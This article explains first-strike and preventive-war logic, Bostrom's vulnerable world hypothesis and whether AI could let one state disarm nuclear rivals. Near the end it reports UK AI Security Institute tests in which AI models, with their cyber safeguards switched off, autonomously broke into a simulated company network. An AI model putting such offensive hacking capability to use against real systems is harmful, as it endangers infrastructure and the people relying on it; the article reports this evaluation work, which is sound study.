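# First-strike incentives from advanced AI: deterrence, national projects and global governance

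## Why a safe first strike makes war more likely

A first-strike incentive is a reason for a state to attack a rival before the rival can attack it or grow too strong to resist. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s while studying nuclear weapons, and it has returned in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect this to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all such tasks. The first state or company to build superintelligence would hold a decisive strategic advantage if it could then dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. The leader would have a motive to use that advantage, and its rivals would have a motive to attack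 before the leader gained it.

Whether AI could provide such a lead is an open question, but the theory of what would happen if it did is much older than AI.

### First strikes and second strikes

Strategists use "first strike" to mean an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's ability to fight back, not just any attack that comes first. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech as US secretary of defense, Robert McNamara (1967) admitted that "first-strike capability" was ambiguous and chose the narrower meaning, the power to eliminate the victim's retaliatory forces. A salvo that caught every enemy bomber on its runway and every missile in its silo would therefore be a first strike, while a single missile fired at a city would be an act of nuclear aggression but not a first strike.

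A state has second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Under McNamara, the United States had 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missile launchers, with most of the submarines hidden at sea at any time, along with 1,000 missiles in underground launchers and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of those weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, so enough would have remained even if a Soviet attack had destroyed four-fifths of the weapons on alert.

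Preemptive and preventive attacks both come before the enemy has attacked, but for different reasons. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. The textbook case is Israel's attack in June 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. In a preventive attack, the attacker expects the rival to be much stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 although no Iraqi attack was imminent. Officials often confuse the two, as the strategist Colin Gray complains at the start of a monograph. He adds that only prevention is controversial.

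### Secure retaliation in the Cold War

American war plans leaned much further towards a preemptive nuclear strike in any crisis before both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, which they did by the mid-1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that nuclear strategists widely believe these forces produced "strategic stability". The reasoning is that a government whose forces can survive an attack has no need to fire on a doubtful warning, and its rival has little to gain from a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), wanted forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

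Each side therefore gains when the other side's weapons are safe. In a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, McNamara read the Soviet Union's new hardened and dispersed silos as a sign of concern about an American first strike, and advised planners to take that concern into account. Missile defences, by contrast, make striking first less dangerous if they are good enough to blunt retaliation. Over lunch at the 1967 Glassboro summit, McNamara explained to a bemused Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why such defences were destabilizing, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

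Submarines protected a deterrent better than bombers or silos did because nobody knew how to find all the submarines at once. Bombers kept constantly in the air were expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack, as Bostrom notes, and a field of silos large enough to guarantee one side's retaliation could threaten the other side with a first strike. If submarines had been easy to track, the Cold War might have had what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike" or Type-2a vulnerability, a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so.

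The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than the logic. There was only one Cold War, and some scholars think surviving it took a good deal of luck. Secure retaliation also did not end the competition between the superpowers. According to the National Security Archive, each refused to accept an inferior position and kept seeking strategic advantage.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

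In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could start a war that neither side wants. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire.

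Schelling found, surprisingly, that rational players with good information do not fall into this spiral. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that probability is below 0.5 for both players (0.2, for example), neither chooses to attack, and mutual fear adds nothing to the danger. If it rises above 0.5 for either player, both choose to attack.

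The spiral returns when warning systems are imperfect. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull, and reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will order its operators to act on weaker evidence. This makes false alarms more likely, which gives its rival good reason to do the same. Schelling concluded that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. An agreement to be slower to act on warnings would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count radars but cannot verify how long a government will wait in a crisis before it decides that an attack is real.

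### When striking first pays

War destroys things, so for any war there ought to be some settlement that both sides would have preferred beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war between rational states must show what kept them from reaching such a settlement. Sometimes the settlement exists, but neither side can rely on the other to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game does not help, because the loser of one round may not survive to play the next.

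Suppose that A and B dispute a stake worth 100, that each side loses 20 if they fight, and that whoever strikes first wins the whole stake with probability 0.9. Striking first is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70. Each side will keep to a peaceful division only if it gets at least 70, but that would take 140, and there is only 100 to divide.

Both would still prefer a deal. The side that strikes first expects 70 and its victim expects 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so if each has an even chance of getting in the first blow, each can expect 30 from war. An even split would give them 50. They cannot hold to it, because either could improve on 50 by attacking. In Fearon's general form, no peaceful outcome is self-enforcing when

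*p*(win if you strike first) − *p*(win if you strike second) > the two sides' combined costs of war,

with the costs measured as a share of the stake. Here the left side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.4.

If each side has forces that would survive a first strike and inflict a further loss of 1,000 on the attacker, striking first is worth 70 − 1,000 = −930, which is worse than a settlement that yields nothing. Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. If the alternative is an even split, worth 50, attacking is better only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 2 per cent, since 70 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 50. But this deterrence could be fragile. If some technology for finding submarines or jamming launch orders cut the chance of retaliation from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the value of attacking would rise from 20 to 60, which is more than an even split is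 worth.

These probabilities are the attacker's own estimates, so a mistaken belief that a first strike is safe can by itself make war more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would ever make a disarming strike reliable, because nobody could test it realistically and the defender has decoys and other countermeasures. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government might attack anyway if it feared that a rival was close to being able to carry out such a strike.

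On Fearon's reading, the advantage of striking first has perhaps never caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, European leaders who held extreme views about the value of moving first did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever diplomats agreed. That would have been a strange conclusion, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks it more plausible that such advantages aggravate other disputes by narrowing the range of settlements that will hold. In the example, if the first striker's chance of winning is 0.5, any division that gives each side at least 30 is stable. If the chance rises to 0.65, each side needs at least 45, which leaves little to negotiate over. The 1914 case is less reassuring about a new technology, because nobody has yet lived at peace with it.

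### When power shifts

Fearon judged preventive motives more common than preemptive ones, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The underlying difficulty is a commitment problem. A rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so its rivals may refuse a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

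A is the rising power and B the declining one. The stake now yields 100 a year for eleven years, or 1,100 in all. War still reduces each side's payoff by 20, and the winner receives all of the remaining yield. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year and a 5 per cent chance after that. If B fights in the first year, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1,100 − 20 = 530.

A could offer B at most the whole 100 in the first year. From the second year there is 1,000 left to divide, and A could expect 0.95 × 1,000 − 20 = 930 by fighting for it, so A would rather fight than concede more than 70 over those ten years. Peace is therefore worth at most 170 to B, which is less than B expects from attacking, so B attacks.

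An even division, worth 550 to each side, would have left both better off than war. A might sincerely promise this division in the first year, but by the second year A would do better by breaking the promise, and B can foresee this.

The political scientist Robert Powell gave a general test in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down when the increase in what one side could secure by fighting is larger than the surplus both sides would save by staying at peace. Here, what A could secure by fighting rises by 400, from 530 to 930, while a war in the first year would waste only 40. Both the size and the speed of the shift matter. If B's chance fell only to 41 per cent, A would just be able to buy B off. A could also buy B off if the chance fell to 5 per cent in ten equal yearly steps, by giving B most of the stake in the early years and less later. Years of gradual AI progress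 would leave room for such bargains, but a lead that opened in a few months might not.

Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack. Both sides know the odds and understand each other's aims, so the problem is hard to fix with hotlines or better intelligence. Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what Russia would do with it in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this logic alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the fear of decline made them more willing to gamble on that.

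Powell also showed that a first-strike advantage amounts to a shift of power. A state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the earlier example, that choice can cut the state's probability of winning from 0.9 to 0.1 without either side building new weapons. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept this connection but find the existing models incomplete because those models explain why fighting starts but not how it resolves the conflict.

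Secrecy can cause wars too. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia about how the two armies compared. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese leaders if they said they were strong, and explaining how they planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A government with a secret AI breakthrough would face the same difficulty. But openness does not always favour peace. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted, and Powell uses the case to argue that some adversaries would fight even if they knew everything about each other.

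The theory offers one way to avoid war without an outside enforcer. If the sources of strength can be transferred, a rising power may protect itself by giving some of them away. Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. A state that gained land sometimes let its rivals gain too, which reduced their reason to attack it.

### The responses

The main proposals for advanced AI try to change different parts of a state's calculation about whether to strike first. Bostrom proposes global governance, a reliable capacity to make states cooperate even where their vital security interests are at stake, which would provide the enforcer they now lack. Supporters of an American AI Manhattan Project want a government-led effort to reach AGI or superintelligence before any rival, so that the advantage goes to a country they trust with it. Under mutual assured AI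 malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance before the balance of power could shift. Under strategies of restraint and resilience, states would forgo such a bid and protect their own forces and societies, so that a rival's lead would be worth less. Plans for international control would limit the development of advanced AI by agreement and depend on verification, which lets each party check that the others comply.

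## Bostrom's argument for global governance

The safe first strike illustrates a broader claim about technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

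### The hypothesis and its terms

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

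Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he is asking which disasters would justify drastic remedies. Someone who values living in a sovereign state might still reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

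In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, causes it. This might happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a Type-2a vulnerability, ordinary governments would have incentives to use their destructive power, so the devastation could happen without anyone having unusual motives.

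### How ordinary governments could cause a disaster

Besides trackable submarines, Bostrom's Cold War counterfactual includes more fragile warheads, so that one nuclear explosion would destroy other weapons over a much wider area, and missile launches that are very hard to detect. Silos would then give less protection, and a government could not fire its missiles before the enemy's arrived. The side that struck first would survive relatively unscathed, or might at least believe that it would.

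One of these conditions may have held for a time. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. If that is right, deterrence survived the loss of one safeguard, perhaps because others remained or because American leaders did not want to test it.

Bostrom points out that a technology could give governments reasons to attack besides the fear of being struck first, for example by making land or raw materials much more valuable to a conqueror. A government might then attack a rival it did not fear.

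Governments that are racing each other can also cause a disaster that none of them wants. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. But such calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom imagines that careful work had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Germany would get it first.

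To see why, suppose that the destruction of the world counts as a loss of 1,000 and an enemy nuclear monopoly as a loss of 50 (these numbers are invented). Testing has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Waiting has no expected loss if the rival also waits, but an expected loss of about 10 + 50 = 60 if the rival tests. A government therefore does better by testing if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above about one in six, even though both sides would be better off if neither did.

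Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is probabilistic. In a note, he applies it to superintelligence, where a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He also lists AI, biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones among the possible sources of a safe first strike.

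### Why lesser remedies fall short

Stopping technological development would be the simplest remedy, but Bostrom thinks that this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. His "technology" includes scientific ideas and institutional designs as well as machines, so stopping it would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere. Researchers and governments could instead slow the most dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This could provide more time, but it would not solve the problem if attack kept its advantage over defence however far technology advanced.

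Changing what people want is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities than for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because only a few powerful states would have to change. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change would be difficult to achieve and expects it to offer only partial protection.

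Caution by one state does little to reduce the danger in a race. If the United States had delayed its atomic test and Germany had not, the world would have run the same risk and Germany would have had the bomb. Appeals for restraint are also weak when the state taking the risk would keep the benefits while everyone shared the danger.

Bostrom's most extreme example of a remedy is a domestic surveillance system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He presents it as an answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities. A government with perfect control over its own population could still attack another government, and the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify. But Bostrom finds it equally plausible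 that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger domestic control would make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse.

### What an enforcer would change

Bostrom concludes that a reliable solution requires effective global governance. He writes that the solution then "becomes trivial", because a global authority could forbid every state to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, the authority could order states to dismantle their weapons and could carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might also keep its own arsenal as a safeguard against any state that tried to rearm.

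Such an authority would act as the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lacked. In the earlier example, where striking first was worth 70 and an even split 50, the split would hold if an enforcer were certain to impose a loss of more than 20 on any attacker. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage from AI could ignore the penalty, so the authority would have to prevent states from gaining such an advantage rather than rely on punishing them afterwards.

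The argument supports global governance only by an authority that can prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop black-ball technologies. The authority does not need to make states cooperate on a host of other issues.

### Why Bostrom would not wait

Bostrom uses the history of the Cold War to answer a government that might accept all this but prefer to act only when a specific danger appeared. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, and they could have reduced it substantially by scrapping most of their weapons. Instead, the world spent well over $10 trillion (in 2018 dollars) on nuclear arms, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

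A greater danger might have produced a greater effort. Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization", since a technology that gave states stronger reasons to strike could also give them stronger reasons to refuse an agreement or break it. Negotiations also take time, and one government may turn against an agreement while another is coming to support it. There could be little time between a clear warning and when protection must be in place. The warning could even come too late if governments dispute the danger or cannot explain it without spreading dangerous knowledge.

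The record of international cooperation is mixed. Bostrom acknowledges that states dealt successfully with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, while their efforts on climate change inspire less confidence. Neither problem required great powers to give up weapons they thought their survival depended on.

### No verdict, and a superpower would do

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to create a global authority, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but that other considerations might outweigh it. He says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of such an authority, partly because he thinks they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the world should create one, all things considered.

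The hypothesis also leaves open who would govern. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He adds that the necessary capacity need not work by fully legitimate means. He is describing what would be enough to stabilize the world, and he does not recommend that any country seek such dominance.

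The concession nevertheless makes global governance harder to distinguish from a national bid for dominance. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and then prevented anyone else from building it, it would have supplied the capacity Bostrom describes, so the hypothesis alone is no reason to prefer a council of states.

One reason for such a preference is that rivals can see a national bid opening up a lead and may attack before it is complete. States that built a common authority together would each have some say in its use, so they would have less to fear from its growth, although a state that stayed outside would face a similar shift in power. Another reason is that a dominant state might confuse its own interests with everyone's. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that emergency measures taken to protect humanity could legitimate "a hegemonic set of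 interests posing as humanity". The nearest historical test of what a leader would do is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bostrom's 2025 proposal for AI, the open global investment model, would spread ownership internationally.

### Is the world vulnerable, and is governance the only answer?

The economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance but not for new dangers. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that policy based on extreme but unlikely scenarios may go badly, because other extreme scenarios would favour less governance and nobody has a good way to weigh them against each other. He also says that no one has shown him a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time.

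The missing data matter less for Type-2a, the safe first strike, than for Type-1. Great powers can clearly devastate civilization, since the superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Evidence for a safe first strike would have to show that they could use such power without suffering for it.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the idea more seriously but points out that it can't be tested in the usual sense. It concerns all possible future technologies, and even a real catastrophe would not show that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. He also describes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make catastrophe nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious. Claims about a particular first-strike technology are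 easier to examine. For example, a navy can measure how often it loses track of a submarine.

Nielsen considers Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that there are alternatives. He would use it only if the hypothesis was highly likely to be true and some catastrophic technology was imminent. This is their most direct disagreement, since Bostrom thinks it may be too late to start by then. Nielsen suggests research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it protected people's liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. He is also uneasy that technical solutions of every kind transfer power to the people who build them.

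Submarines gave the superpowers another way to reduce the danger of a first strike, without any authority above them. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, generalizes from such cases. It argues that most dangerous technologies will have antidotes, as vaccines can protect against engineered diseases, and that faster progress brings them sooner. Bostrom accepts that new technology can remove a vulnerability, but he sees no guarantee that a defence will exist or arrive in time. Faster progress also has a drawback here, because rapid shifts in power are harder to bargain over.

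In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and their risks in advance, so that governments could direct development at its source instead of regulating dangerous inventions once they appear. But a map of technologies that favour the attacker would interest every military, and rivals would still need a way to ensure that none of them developed those technologies.

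### The danger of a world authority

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured it, the regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to govern.

Critics have explained why a totalitarian world state might last. Econlib (2005) argued that totalitarian states that coexist with freer ones must either expose their future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind, a dilemma that a totalitarian world state would not face. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could no longer escape a bad government by moving to another country.

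Bostrom's own account of Type-2a includes a version of this danger. He imagines rulers with a centralized AI police force to suppress revolt and robots to replace workers. Such rulers could kill much of their population without losing power or wrecking the economy, although he notes that the same technologies might also give them less reason to do so. A world authority with these tools could recreate the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

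Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes the comparison harder. Civilization could probably recover from the death of 15 per cent of its people, which is enough to meet his definition, but a global tyranny that suppressed all opposition might be permanent. A small chance of permanent tyranny could therefore outweigh a larger chance of a disaster that only just met the definition.

Hanson raises a different worry in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. A suicidal mood or gross misjudgment among the leaders of a sufficiently powerful government could lead it to destroy civilization along with itself, and even a small yearly risk of this becomes serious over a long period. Readers of Overcoming Bias replied that institutions dampen swings of mood and that a world government would reduce the number of actors with such power. One of them applied the annual suicide rate for individuals,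 about 13 in 100,000, to governments. At that rate, a single government would have a 1.3 per cent chance of destroying itself within a century, and the chance that at least one of nine governments would do so is about 11 per cent. The rate is arbitrary, and the comparison assumes that several states already have the power to end civilization. If they do not, a world government might create that danger.

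Defenders can also point out that Bostrom's argument calls for an authority with a narrow task. Inspecting a few large weapons programmes would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, and current plans for AI treaties rely on similarly narrow limits. Even so, the authority would need to be strong enough to compel a great power, and it might use that strength for other purposes.

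Bostrom suggests a safeguard for surveillance systems that he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. A world authority could adopt similar rules, but the vetoes that prevented abuse might also prevent action in an emergency. Bostrom leaves open how well such designs would work. He argues that a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it forestalled a more dangerous one begun in a crisis.

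### Does "effective" governance assume the solution?

Bostrom's claim that governance would make the solution trivial is close to true by definition, since global governance that could reliably make states cooperate would already have solved the problem. The difficulty is establishing it, because states that cannot trust each other not to strike first would have to disarm, admit inspectors and refrain from seizing control of the global authority.

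A global authority would also not necessarily use its power well. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that governments can already tax pollution, yet most spend billions subsidising cars and fossil fuels. In the comments, a defender of Bostrom replied that he analyses extreme measures more than he advocates them, and that ordinary countermeasures fail against a black ball by definition. The essay's author answered that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition makes it so. They were discussing Type-1 vulnerabilities, but the same question arises for the term "safe first strike". If the term excludes every other remedy by definition, it cannot show that a real technology, such as AI, would leave states with no alternative.

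In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that existing forms of government do not seem able to manage a whole world, and that a world government of this kind would probably not last long. He worries more about a competent one with bad goals, because it could prevent rivals from ever arising.

Whether states could create an effective authority depends partly on when they try. In the earlier example of a shift in power, A and B each expected 530 from a war in the first year, so both would have gained from an authority that guaranteed them an even division worth 550. By the second year, A could expect 930 of the remaining 1,000 by fighting and would refuse any arrangement that gave it less. This supports Bostrom's case for starting before anyone has a commanding lead. The authority would also have to be strong enough to restrain A by the second year, because a promise to strengthen it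 later would be no more credible than A's promise to share.

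## How AI could give one state or company a decisive advantage

The case for acting early assumes that AI could give one state or company a commanding lead. Nuclear weapons make this doubtful, because even a very advanced state must still bargain with a rival that can destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the problem in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, they said that if AI undermined deterrence, it could give a state unrivalled power to coerce others. For them, the central question is whether AI will give any state that power.

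### Two levels of advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that burn out electronics, or much better drones. A state with a strategic monopoly could also prevent nuclear retaliation, so it could decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly would give a state a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear powers.

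The holder of subnuclear dominance could still win conventional wars quickly and coerce countries that have no nuclear protection, but it could not safely push a nuclear rival to the point of collapse. The boundary might be hard to see in a crisis. For example, an attack on a power grid could also cut communications with missile bases, and the victim would have to guess whether the attacker meant to disarm it.

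### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its submarines and truck-mounted missiles at about the same time.

Suppose a rival keeps ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. In the earlier example, attacking was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 2 per cent. Meeting that threshold would require a success rate of about 99.8 per cent against each submarine. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet and a good countermeasure could hide it again.

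AI could help an attacker find submarines by picking faint engine noise out of data from thousands of sensors. But light and radar barely penetrate seawater, and software cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. The attacker would need sensors across the patrol areas and weapons close enough to use at once. It would also have to keep track of each submarine until the attack. A submarine that travels at 5 knots for a day after its last detection could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England. The defender could also build quieter submarines, deploy decoys, attack the sensors or keep its fleet in waters its own forces protect.

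These countermeasures work best between rivals of similar skill. The United States could reportedly track Soviet submarines for a time, which suggests what a large technical lead can do. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the danger lies in such a gap. A successful first strike could begin and end a war between great powers within hours, so even a temporary gap might be decisive.

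Russia, China and North Korea also carry missiles on trucks. AI can search satellite images far faster than human analysts, and radar satellites can see at night and through cloud. The attacker would still need almost continuous coverage. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour during the half-hour flight of the attacker's missile can end up 20 kilometres from where it was last seen, so the attacker must redirect the missile in flight or bombard the whole area. Tunnels and dummy launchers make the real launchers harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but Iraq was also a much weaker opponent than Russia or China.

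### Missile defence

An attacker that could not destroy all of a rival's weapons in a first strike might try to shoot down the rest after they were launched. If the rival had 200 warheads and the strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, 20 would survive. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let through two. Two capabilities that are each well short of perfect could therefore come close to disarming a rival when combined, which is probably the best reason to take the prospect seriously.

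To have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 20 warheads, the defence would need to stop each one about 97 per cent of the time. If two got through, they could destroy two cities. Few governments would accept that loss in an optional war, but one that expected to be at a rival's mercy within a year might.

AI might help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys, which is one of the hardest problems in missile defence. The defender would still have to build and deploy the interceptors, and rivals could watch this happening and add missiles of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, which was meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, failed despite heavy investment.

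### Command systems and deception

Retaliation also depends on people and machines that detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order. An attacker that broke this chain would not need to find the submarines. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that armed forces are integrating AI increasingly closely with nuclear command, control and communications. That could give hackers more ways into those systems.

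Governments have long planned for the loss of their command systems. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. An attacker would have to defeat several separate command channels at once and keep them down long enough to destroy the forces or make their commanders give up. It could not rehearse on the real systems without risking discovery, and a routine software update could remove the vulnerability it planned to use. Fearon's doubt about untested disarming strikes applies especially strongly to this kind of attack.

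AI could also make deception easier, but experts disagree about whom this would help. Hendrycks and colleagues say that mutual assured destruction might be eroded by weapons such as a "fog of war machine", an AI that hides true intentions behind elaborate deceptions. The phrase comes from the policy researcher Edward Geist, who reaches the opposite conclusion. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his argument that AI may improve deception more than detection and so allow deterrence to hold. Geist's view is more convincing for submarines and launchers, because an attacker must find nearly every real target and the defender needs only a few good hiding places to prevent that. Deception that confuses a warning system or a chain of command is more dangerous.

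Defenders as well as attackers can misjudge the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises that the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear forces depend on beliefs about technological progress as well as on progress itself. A government that wrongly thought an enemy could find its submarines might keep its other missiles ready for immediate launch.

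### What recent cyber tests found

Of AI's uses as a weapon, hacking has advanced furthest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

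AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Even if the models could break into one company without these advantages, that would not show that they could disarm a state. A disarming cyberattack would have to reach many isolated military systems, stay hidden in all of them and then work everywhere at once on the first attempt, none of which AISI tested.

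Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, it can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. AISI considers its own results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

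These capabilities point more clearly towards subnuclear dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems can go years without security updates, because operators cannot easily interrupt them or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker with a few months' lead could exploit flaws that the defender's AI had not yet found. Even if the AI had found them, the defender would still need to install the repairs.

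### Faster weapons research and economic growth

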